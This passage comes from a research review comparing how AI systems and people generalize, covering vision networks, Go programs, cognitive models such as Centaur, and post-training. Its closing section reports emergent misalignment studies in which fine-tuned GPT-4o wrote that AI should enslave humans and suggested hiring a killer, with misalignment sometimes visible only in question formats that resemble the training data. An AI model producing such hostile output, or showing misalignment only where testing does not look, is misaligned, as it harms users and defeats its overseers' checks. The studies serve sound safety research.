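A network's likeness to people on mildly altered images is also a poor guide to its likeness on severely altered ones. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tested 31 networks and sorted the alterations by how much they reduced people's accuracy, because blur and noise have no natural common scale. On mild alterations, convolutional networks, an older design that analyses an image starting from small neighbouring patches, erred more like people than vision transformers did. On severe alterations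 the order reversed, and under heavy blur and noise the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero.

No network in that study approached the level of agreement between people, but the study did not include the leading commercial models. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the human observers. Four of these also matched or exceeded the average error consistency between two people (0.49), and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The other 30 were below that average, although several were as accurate as those four.

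This is the best evidence so far that a machine's errors on altered images can resemble a person's as closely as another person's do, but it is limited. The scores are imprecise because they come from only 80 images, and the human standard is loose, since scores for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The silhouettes and people's answers to them have been public for years, so commercial models may have trained on them. Athreya and Malladi also fitted the final classification step of 15 of the other networks to more silhouettes from the same collection, so silhouettes were not a new kind of input for them.

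The study also included three other tasks, such as picking the odd one out of three colours. Models that ranked high on one task often did not rank high on another, and the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. A model that makes human-like errors on silhouettes may therefore still group colours or objects differently from people.

### Images made to expose differences

In all these experiments, the researchers choose the alterations in advance. They can also search for images that competing models of recognition classify differently. Golan and colleagues (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, start with random noise and adjust it in small steps until two networks disagree about what it shows. One network might label the result a 3 and the other a 7. The researchers then ask people what they see, without having to decide on a correct answer beforehand. People's answers cannot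 agree with both networks, so each image provides evidence against at least one of them.

Searching for controversial images, which two networks label differently, provides a much more severe test than a held-out set. If two networks give the same label to 999 of every 1,000 photographs, a held-out set of 1,000 would contain about one that distinguishes them, whereas every image in a set of 100 controversial ones does. The search targets cases where networks can fit the same data and still disagree. Golan and colleagues applied it to networks that recognize handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that no network fully predicted people's judgements.

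The method cannot find a mistake that both networks make. This is a serious limitation because Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks they tested shared more errors with one another than people did.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used a search that needs only one network. The search produces metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. The researchers recorded a network's activity at one stage as it processed a natural image, then adjusted a noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage.

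Many such images usually exist. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture consists of 150,528 numbers, so if a late stage of the network has only 1,000 units, many different pictures must produce almost the same activity there. This is not a fault in itself, because any observer who recognizes cats has to ignore differences in their position, size and lighting. The test is whether people ignore the same differences as the network.

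Feather and colleagues generated images that matched a natural image in a network's late-stage activity, so the network treated the two as equivalent. Many of these images were completely unrecognizable to people. Changing the networks and their training made the images easier to recognize but did not remove the discrepancy. Other networks often failed to recognize the images too, so part of what each network ignored was specific to that network. These results are evidence about the networks' internal representations as well as their choices. Tests on held-out photographs could not have provided this evidence, because the network labels those photographs correctly.

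Human judgments can also guide the search. *MAME* describes a procedure that repeatedly adjusts images according to whether participants can tell them apart. The results suggest that the network in the experiment matches people better in high-level features than in low-level ones such as fine texture.

Such searches can show that a network's rule differs from people's, but not how often the difference will matter, because cameras are unlikely to produce these images. A search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence of a match than it seems, since a better search might find a difference.

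### Training on human similarity judgements

If a network and a person treat different things as alike, a natural remedy is to train the network on what people consider alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this in four steps:

1. They took an existing set of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who had each looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out.
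2. They adjusted the internal representations of a large network so that the distances between objects reproduced people's choices, and also how uncertain people were. This "teacher" predicted 61.7 per cent of the choices on test data, where the noise ceiling was 66.7 per cent.
3. The teacher then judged ten million sets of three photographs, far more than people could have judged.
4. The researchers fine-tuned several other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

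Before fine-tuning, the networks erred mainly on broad categories. One represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. After fine-tuning, it placed lizards near other animals.

The researchers collected new human judgements to test this. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority of people in 36 to 57 per cent of cases, and the fine-tuned ones in 66 to 69 per cent. The fine-tuned networks' rates are above the 62 per cent agreement among people, which is possible because a majority's answer varies less than an individual's. The fine-tuned networks also tended to be uncertain about the sets of pictures that took people longest to judge, a tendency that was weak or absent in the original networks.

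Fine-tuning also helped when the inputs changed. Every network improved on a group of tests that use different subgroups of a category for training and testing, as if a network learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognize others. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier. When a fine-tuned network disagreed with one that had not learned from human judgements, every participant sided with the fine-tuned network more often. This is stronger evidence of likeness than the gains in accuracy, because a network can make fewer errors without its remaining errors resembling those people make.

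The fine-tuned networks still fall short on fine distinctions within a category, where they agreed with people in 59 to 63 per cent of cases, against a noise ceiling of 66 per cent. They also do not adjust for context, whereas a person might group a dog with a wolf when thinking about animals and with a lead when thinking about a walk. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that similarity judgements may vary between cultures, and that a perfect match may be undesirable because human judgement has flaws and contradictions.

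### Does better performance bring networks closer to people?

For several years, networks that recognized objects more accurately also resembled primate vision more closely, which suggested that networks would become human-like without special effort. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this relationship no longer holds and has partly reversed.

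Their first piece of evidence comes from Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well networks predict the activity of neurons in the visual system of monkeys. Predictions improved with accuracy until networks classified about 70 per cent of a standard set of photographs correctly and explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Networks more accurate than that made worse predictions. The researchers found the same reversal in a second set of recordings, where a 2023 network with better than human accuracy predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

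Researchers also compared the parts of a picture that people and networks rely on to recognize an object. Players of an online game had marked the regions they considered important, and the researchers estimated which pixels most affected each network's decision. The match between people and networks improved as networks became more accurate, but past a certain accuracy it dropped sharply, as networks began to use backgrounds and even watermarks.

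This does not contradict the results of Muttenthaler and colleagues, who trained networks to reproduce human judgements, whereas Linsley and colleagues studied networks that developers had mostly trained for accuracy. Linsley and colleagues also improved the match by training networks to rely on the regions that people had marked. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) varied the sharpness, contrast and colour of the training images in the way that human vision changes from infancy to adulthood. Their networks relied more on shape and were more robust to distortions. Developers can make networks more human-like in certain respects, but they should not expect better performance alone to have this effect.

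However, the evidence does not establish that better performance makes networks less human-like. Estimates of which pixels matter to a network are only approximate. The four commercial models whose errors on silhouettes were as human-like as a person's were also more accurate than people, though they may still rely on different features from those people use.

Training a network to be human-like also weakens some of the evidence that it is. Once developers have fine-tuned a network on human odd-one-out judgements, they should expect it to score well on similar tasks whether or not it has become more human-like in other ways. Tests with controversial images and metamers would be better evidence because the network wasn't trained on them.

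### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

The board game Go is a test case in which machines are far better than people. Two players take turns placing stones to control territory, and can capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is stronger than any human player.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and this program won more than 97 per cent of its games. It plays Go badly enough that an amateur could beat it. Its most effective method is to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo responds too late to the danger, which a competent human player would see. The same method worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's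 help.

This error shows that a system can be far better than people on nearly all the cases it encounters and still make a mistake that no competent person would make. Such positions probably came up rarely when KataGo played itself, because neither side had a reason to create them. KataGo was never meant to imitate people, so the error is not a failure of imitation.

The weakness has proved difficult to repair, and it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: training KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the problem, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood an opponent newly trained to beat the repaired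 program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring trick. The retrained programs seem to have learned to handle particular examples but not the general idea that a ring of stones can be surrounded.

Few settings are more favourable than Go for repairing a learned system's flaws. The rules never change, a computer can play any number of practice games, and every game has an indisputable result. A developer trying to make an AI system equally robust at treating hospital patients would have none of these advantages.

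However, the attacker needed a great deal of practice against KataGo to find the weakness, and ordinary opponents would be unlikely to find it by accident. The result's importance for other systems therefore depends on whether anything is searching for their errors. A hostile user might search for them, and training can have the same effect, because a system rewarded by a learned judge gets very many attempts to find outputs that the judge scores too highly.

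## Comparing people and machines in psychology experiments

Altered photographs and Go positions each test a single skill. Psychology experiments cover much more of what people do, including how they gamble, remember lists, assign blame and guess one another's goals. Researchers can write many of these experiments out as text, give them to a language model, and compare its answers with those of the original participants.

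Centaur is the most ambitious model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; revised version in *Nature*, 2025) turned 160 experiments into text, covering 60,092 participants and over ten million choices. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of the participants' sessions. They kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained only an added set, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. The training loss counted only the participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict those choices and not the wording of the experimenters' instructions.

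### Centaur's score on four kinds of test

Before each choice, Centaur reads the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, then gives every option a probability. Its score for that choice is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the participant chose. The overall score is the average over all choices, and lower is better. A model that gave the chosen option 50 per cent every time would score 0.69. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64 per cent.

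Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. The percentages in the table are the scores converted to typical probabilities.

| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | The people | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Magic carpets | The cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
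| Maggie's farm | A third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | The type of task | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the people in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 per cent, who did the same tasks and so were not outside the training distribution in any important sense. Centaur predicted their choices better than the specialized models did in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had such a model.

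The magic carpets come from a new version of a task Centaur was trained on. In the original, a player chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then looks for treasure there. Some players repeat whatever led to treasure last time, while others work out which spaceship is more likely to reach the better planet. The new version replaced the spaceships with carpets but kept the underlying task the same, so a model that did not use the story would have performed just as well.

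Maggie's farm is a game of repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. Centaur had trained on many such games with two options and none with three. But according to a footnote in the preprint, the training data also included games with more than three options, so three options fell within the range it had trained on. The specialized model was also a weak baseline. It scored 0.98, where lower is better, and guessing evenly among the three options would score 1.10.

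The logic test was the furthest from the fine-tuning data, because the researchers had deliberately left out every study of logical reasoning. It used items based on the Law School Admission Test, whose questions normally offer five answers. Giving each of the five equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. If the experiment kept that format, Centaur's advantage over Llama shows only that fine-tuning made its predictions less bad, perhaps by making them less confident. Llama's original training data also probably included similar questions from the web, so even this task was new only relative to the fine-tuning data.

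Binz and colleagues report good results on six more experiments outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic games. They also let Centaur continue from its own choices instead of a real participant's, so that errors could build up. In the spaceship task, it produced both kinds of player, and mixtures of the two, rather than one average player. Centaur did well on this test, which is harder than predicting the next choice, but the task was familiar.

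### A model of behaviour without cognition

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of the mind has to rule some things out. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall over time. Orr and colleagues point out that the method behind Centaur could fit data with either pattern as easily as it fits real data.

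One of Centaur's results seems to count against this. In a task where the player predicts an opponent's moves, it predicted human opponents correctly 64 per cent of the time but an artificial one only 35 per cent of the time, and human participants had shown the same difference. So the trained model does not predict human and non-human behaviour equally well. But this tendency comes from the training data, not from a limit in the design, so there is little reason to expect it to hold outside that data.

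Tests of memory and speed suggest that a model's resemblance to people doesn't always hold outside its training distribution. O'Grady (2025) reported for *Science* that critics had found Centaur recalling far too many digits and giving superhuman reaction times. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues got it to respond in one millisecond and to recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. The digits remain in a language model's input, so it can copy them. If most lists in the training data were short enough for people to remember, "copy the list" would have fitted people's answers about as well as "copy the list until memory runs out".

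Orr and colleagues also note that nobody has given people the text versions of the experiments. In one task, 463 participants had to press a key for some signals and hold back for others under time pressure, whereas Centaur reads a transcript in which no time passes. The input was similarly unequal in the vision studies, where networks received fine detail that people never saw. Researchers could give people and Centaur the same input by running the text versions with people.

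In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to what they call the ascription fallacy, which is explaining a machine's output by the theory that explains the same output in people. They propose judging a system on how closely its structure follows the mind's and how many tasks it covers, as well as on how well its performance matches people's. They also gave other language models a description of how the spaceship task works, without training them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

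Centaur's internal activity also predicts brain scans better than Llama's, which Binz and colleagues took as a sign that its representations had become more human. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without Centaur's special training could also agree closely with the scans. If several differently trained systems fit the choices and the scans equally well, neither fit shows which one has a human mechanism. The result concerns only one task, and it doesn't show that Centaur will behave differently from people in any particular situation.

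Binz and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly to these critics. Orr and colleagues say that the *Nature* version softened the preprint's claim to have unified the study of cognition. Kritik Bakis' article mentions a more modest use that Binz has in mind, trying out experiments on Centaur before running them with people. For that use, Centaur must make human-like choices in new experiments, but it doesn't need a human mechanism.

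### Does Centaur follow the instructions?

A participant who has pressed the left button in nine of the last ten rounds will probably press it again. If the participant keeps pressing left nine times in ten, a model that always gives "left" a probability of 90 per cent would score about 0.33 without using the instructions at all, which is better than Centaur's average of 0.44. Some of Centaur's success could therefore come from patterns in people's earlier answers.

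Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, investigated this by altering the instructions. If, for example, the instructions told everyone to press the left button regardless of the reward, most people would do so, but a model that relied on familiar patterns would keep predicting the usual mixture of choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur is fundamentally limited in its ability to understand instructions.

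The evidence for this is fairly narrow. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes an outside researcher, Burr, who said that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best when its context was intact. Centaur must therefore make some use of what it is told. Burr still thought that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof to Centaur's defenders. Live Science adds that they did not address Centaur's success in new scenarios.

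*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) found some contrary evidence. It tested Centaur and Llama on nine published experiments on how people read code, with between 14 and 208 participants each. Participants did tasks such as working out a piece of code's output or rating its readability. Centaur's fine-tuning data included nothing like these tasks, yet its predictions were closer to people's answers than Llama's were. Removing parts of the input showed that Centaur depended less than Llama on the participants' earlier answers and benefited more from information about the task.

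Lehmen and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama, which does not show whether Centaur changes its answers as people would when the instructions are altered. Fine-tuning could have made the model more responsive to the task but still much less responsive than a person to an odd instruction. They also kept the original instructions where possible, so they did not test a familiar task with an unfamiliar rule.

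### CogGym and the number game

Centaur's developers chose most of the tests on which it did well. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, with 258 experiments from 100 papers. The experiments cover everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, what someone wants, or how objects will move. An AI agent translated each experiment into a standard format, and researchers checked the result against the original. People and models can then receive closely matched instructions, pictures and questions.

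Wu and colleagues tested 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026, running each model ten times on every question. Their main measure is R², the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's. It is 1 if the averages rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, with 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. The noise ceilings were between 0.92 and 0.95. Larger models generally matched people better, but the improvement was much slower than on tests of mathematics, science and coding.

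Centaur scored 0.42 on text, while a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Meta had trained to follow instructions scored 0.48. This comparison does not isolate the effect of Centaur's fine-tuning, because Centaur started from a version without instruction training. Centaur's input also normally includes a participant's earlier choices, and CogGym requires answers in a format unlike Centaur's training transcripts. Even so, fine-tuning on 160 experiments did not produce a model that matches people unusually well on other experiments.

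Noise in the human data cannot account for the whole gap. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84. Gemini's mean on the same experiments was 0.62, ranging from 0.15 on one video experiment to 0.95 on one text experiment. In three of the 15, Gemini was closer to the original participants than the new participants were.

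Superhuman ability doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Only 11 experiments reported accuracy, and in those people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 0.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some models could name an experiment's source paper from the materials alone. Gemini did so for 29 of 175 experiments, but it did not match people significantly better when it recalled the title more accurately.

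One of the clearest disagreements between people and models comes from an experiment on how people generalize from numbers. Participants saw a few outputs of an unknown program and judged whether another number was likely to come next. Given 15, 39 and 35, only 18 per cent thought 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run, with the stated reason that all the numbers were odd.

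The rules "odd numbers" and "numbers from 15 to 39" both fit the three examples. Suppose the program picks at random from the whole numbers between 1 and 100 that fit its rule. There are 50 odd numbers, so under the first rule the chance of getting these three in this order is 1 in 50³, or 1 in 125,000. There are 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so under the second rule the chance is 1 in 25³, or 1 in 15,625, which is eight times higher. Someone who considered only these two rules, and found them equally plausible at first, would now give "odd numbers" a probability of one in nine. They would think 41 unlikely, since only "odd numbers" allows it. Someone who found "odd numbers" much more plausible from the start would think 41 likely.

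People and models given the same three numbers can therefore disagree because their inductive biases differ. Wu and colleagues think that people consider both exact rules and looser similarities, such as being in the teens or thirties, while the models use the first compact rule that fits. Only 11 people answered this question, so the 18 per cent is two people, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 per cent. The researchers also picked this example because the disagreement was severe.

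Participants agreed more closely on another of the severe cases. They saw an object under a cloth and had to say which of two uncovered objects it was, and 28 of the 29 chose a bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table in every run, and Opus did so in nine runs out of ten. Gemini's answer described the cloth's outline as a flat surface with four legs and did not account for how cloth hangs over a frame.

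### Extending a rule to new cases

Experimenters who design the training themselves can control much more precisely how far a new case lies from the training data. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) by inventing small languages in which a word might stand for a coloured circle or for an instruction such as "repeat three times". The meanings changed from one training episode to the next, so the network had to learn how to combine words instead of memorizing their meanings.

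People and the network each saw a few examples in a new language and then interpreted new combinations. Both were right about 80 per cent of the time. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating word by word in the order given, partly because its training included such mistakes. But in other tests it failed completely when the answer had to be longer than any in training or the sentence had a new kind of structure. The network is small and old, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that human-like performance on new combinations of words does not always extend to new lengths or structures.

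Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested whether models can extend a rule for changing one's mind. They used transcripts of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. In their game, a model plays the court, receives the evidence in three rounds, and states the probability that the defendant is guilty.

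The researchers trained three small models on a formula with two adjustable parameters, α and β:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

Here the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if the defendant were innocent. Suppose the court starts with a 50 per cent probability of guilt and hears evidence of strength 4. If α and β are both 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and the new probability is 80 per cent. Raising β to 1.5 makes the court overreact and gives 89 per cent, while lowering it to 0.5 gives 67 per cent.

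During training, the models received a higher reward the closer their stated probability was to the formula's. Cheng and colleagues then tested them on three rules that weren't used in training. On Bayesian updating, the average error fell in all three models, most in Mistral-7B, from 0.30 to 0.08. On affine distortion, in which people move only part of the way to the Bayesian answer, the error fell clearly in one model and hardly changed in the others. On motivated updating, in which people weigh accuracy against the wish to keep their old belief, the error rose in all three, from about 0.19 to 0.26 on average.

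The models succeeded on Bayesian updating, but this barely tested new behaviour, because training had used values of α and β between 0.5 and 1.5, and Bayes' rule sets both to 1, the middle of that range. Of the three rules, only motivated updating differed greatly from the training rule, and on it the models ended up further from the target than before training. Training had apparently moved their answers towards the formula they had learned, even when another rule applied.

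In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of rules and reported that errors fell by 26.5 per cent for parameters outside the training distribution. The ranges they list do not fully support that description. Values of α and β ranged from 0 to 2 in training, and the test values, from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 1.6 to 2, all fell within that range. For the other two rules tested, half of the test range was inside the training range. All the targets in both experiments were equations, so neither experiment compared the trained models with people's own answers.

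### Language models as substitute participants

If language models answered the way people do, researchers could test a questionnaire or a policy on thousands of simulated people in an afternoon. They would then depend on the models behaving like people in the cases where there was no human data.

The 11–20 money request game shows how this can go wrong. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, but 19 is better if the other player asks for 20, 18 is better if the other asks for 19, and so on. When Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012, about 30 per cent of their participants asked for 18 and a similar share asked for 17. Most participants therefore thought two or three steps ahead.

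Yuan Gao and colleagues gave this game to a range of language models in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025). Almost none of the models and methods they tried reproduced the human distribution. They failed for varied and hard-to-predict reasons, including the language of the prompt and the role the model was asked to play. These models are no longer current, but the game can be explained in a few sentences, so a researcher might well have assumed that a simulation of it would work.

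A model can also match people's average answer without matching how much their answers vary. In CogGym, answers from repeated runs of GPT-5.2 varied 72 per cent as much as people's answers, compared with 38 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 per cent for Claude Opus. A researcher who treated ten runs of Claude Opus as ten participants would conclude that people differ much less than they do.

Wu and colleagues got better results by asking the models to estimate how a group of people would answer. On text experiments, this reduced the median distance between Gemini's distribution and the human one from 0.29 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini can therefore predict human disagreement that it doesn't reproduce in its own answers. Such predictions may be enough for someone designing a survey, but not for someone relying on a system to act as people do, because that depends on the system's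 own choices.

Developers often try to add variety by describing a character for the model to play. Cheng and colleagues compared this with giving the model an equation for how a particular court weighed evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with 80 per cent of the real Old Bailey verdicts in ten court sessions when given the equation, and 71 per cent when given a character description. Two Llama models did slightly worse with the equation. The researchers fitted each session's equation to that session's verdicts, so the comparison does not show how well either method would predict a new case.

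### What a five-minute conversation samples

In a Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent version, with five-minute conversations, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When they told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent without that instruction.

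If judges could not tell the machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the human about half the time. They picked it 73 per cent of the time, so they evidently noticed some difference and mistook it for a sign of humanity. The result therefore does not prove that the machine had become indistinguishable from a person, as many people thought. The test measures how well a machine meets judges' expectations of a person, which is not quite the same as whether it makes the choices a person would make.

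A five-minute conversation is also a very small sample. If a system gives an unmistakably non-human reply once in every thousand, and a conversation contains ten of its replies, only about 1 per cent of conversations would include such a reply. Judges also tend to ask about everyday life, opinions and feelings, which are common subjects in language models' training text. Even if they asked about stranger things, the system would only have to describe what it would do. Like Block's machine with its stored conversations, the system could pass every short test and fail a longer one.

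### Which departures from the training data have been tested

Researchers have tested small departures from the training distribution most thoroughly. Centaur predicts new people well, and it handles a new story or an extra option in a familiar game. The evidence is weaker for new types of task. Centaur beat Llama on logic and on reading code, but that is a low standard, and no model came close to the human ceiling on CogGym. Results were mostly bad when researchers changed the rule people were supposed to follow, or the length of what they had to remember or produce.

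These studies also tended to change one thing at a time. If a task can differ from the training data in its story, number of options, instructions, length and type, there are 31 possible combinations of changes, and a real situation may involve several changes at once. CogGym's experiments vary in many ways at once, but nobody knows which of these experiments resemble the models' training text, so a model could score well because it was trained on similar material.

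Nearly all the experiments were short and had low stakes, and CogGym doesn't yet include any in which a participant's answer affects what happens next. Researchers could run longer experiments with higher stakes, in which answers do affect what follows. But any direct comparison needs people in the same situation as the machine, so it cannot show what would count as human-like for a system that runs in a thousand copies or has its memory erased each night.

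## How further training changes the way language models behave in new situations

A language model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant or agent through post-training, which usually combines fine-tuning on good replies with rewards for preferred replies and for success at tasks such as mathematics problems. Post-training covers far fewer kinds of situation than the original text, but it adjusts parameters that can affect the model's behaviour everywhere. Post-training may therefore remove a base model's resemblance to people.

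### Do assistants still predict people?

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, and comes from a group that includes Centaur's developers. The group collected transcripts of hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability language models gave to the participants' choices. Base models from three families predicted these choices better than post-trained versions of the same models in almost every case. On average, models trained to follow instructions did worse than their base models by 0.11 standard deviations, models trained to reason step by step by 0.14, and models trained to handle images by 0.07.

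Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so these effects are very small. But they are consistent. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving. It was widest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

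After post-training, models' favourite answers matched people's less often than before, which overconfidence alone would not cause. But further training can bring a model closer to people if it trains on their choices. Centaur predicted people's choices in tasks it had not trained on better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. They tested 45 models on 20 sets of human answers to surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other questions. A model had to predict what share of a group gave each answer, and scored 0 if it did no better than assuming equal shares and 100 for a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9.

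The benefit of instruction training depended almost entirely on how much people agreed. Across 13 pairs of models, the training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the training lowered the score. For a question with two answers, the effect changes from a gain to a loss roughly where people split three to one. Hu and colleagues estimated that instruction training directly added 6.46 points, probably because the models followed the task better, and subtracted 1.74 points by making their predictions less varied.

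The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they obtained the models' predictions in different ways. Binz and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to each person's next choice. Hu and colleagues read base models' predictions from similar probabilities, but asked instruction-trained models to state the percentages in words. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 59 American survey questions about the economy. The model answered many times as an interviewee in one condition, and stated what share of people would choose each answer in the other. The table shows the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the real one, so lower is better.

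| Model | Answering as a person: base | Answering as a person: post-trained | Stating the shares: base | Stating the shares: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made all three models much worse at answering as people do, but made two of them somewhat better at describing what people answer. The base models had only modest success, since assuming an equal share for each answer would score 0.271. They did clearly better than that baseline on a second measure, which gives credit for near misses. They understated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, to about 70 per cent of their real size, while the post-trained models exaggerated those differences, roughly doubling them.

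Training in reasoning has also had mixed results. *SimBench* found no meaningful gain from letting models reason for longer before they predicted people's answers. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), which compares judgements of 121 games, reasoning models matched people better than other models did. But OpenAI's GPT-5 matched people less closely than the earlier o3 did, and matched game theory more closely. Perhaps better reasoning makes a model more like people until it reasons about as well as they do, and less like them after that. The more accurate image classifiers showed a similar pattern.

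### A narrow lesson with broad effects

These changes are all gradual, but a much more abrupt one occurred when researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each, a user asked for help with code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming tasks. Its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. It suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a killer, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, and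 the effect was almost absent in weaker models.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and they ran several controls to find its cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, and neither did fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests, which made the model compliant but not hostile. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user in each example had asked for it, say for a lesson on security, and the effect did not appear. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

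Fine-tuning on number sequences can also make a language model misaligned. Researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and deleted the instruction from the resulting training data. The sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on these sequences gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of the question resembled the training examples. A developer who tested such a model only with questions in an ordinary format could miss most of the misalignment.

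This is an example of underdetermination in a real system. The 6,000 examples fit both the rule "put flaws in code" and the rule "harm the user", so they do not determine how the model should answer a question about a marriage. The model's inductive bias determined that, and it favoured the broader rule to some extent.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects increased the misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the misalignment was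 broad but varied across questions. The model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted this variation.

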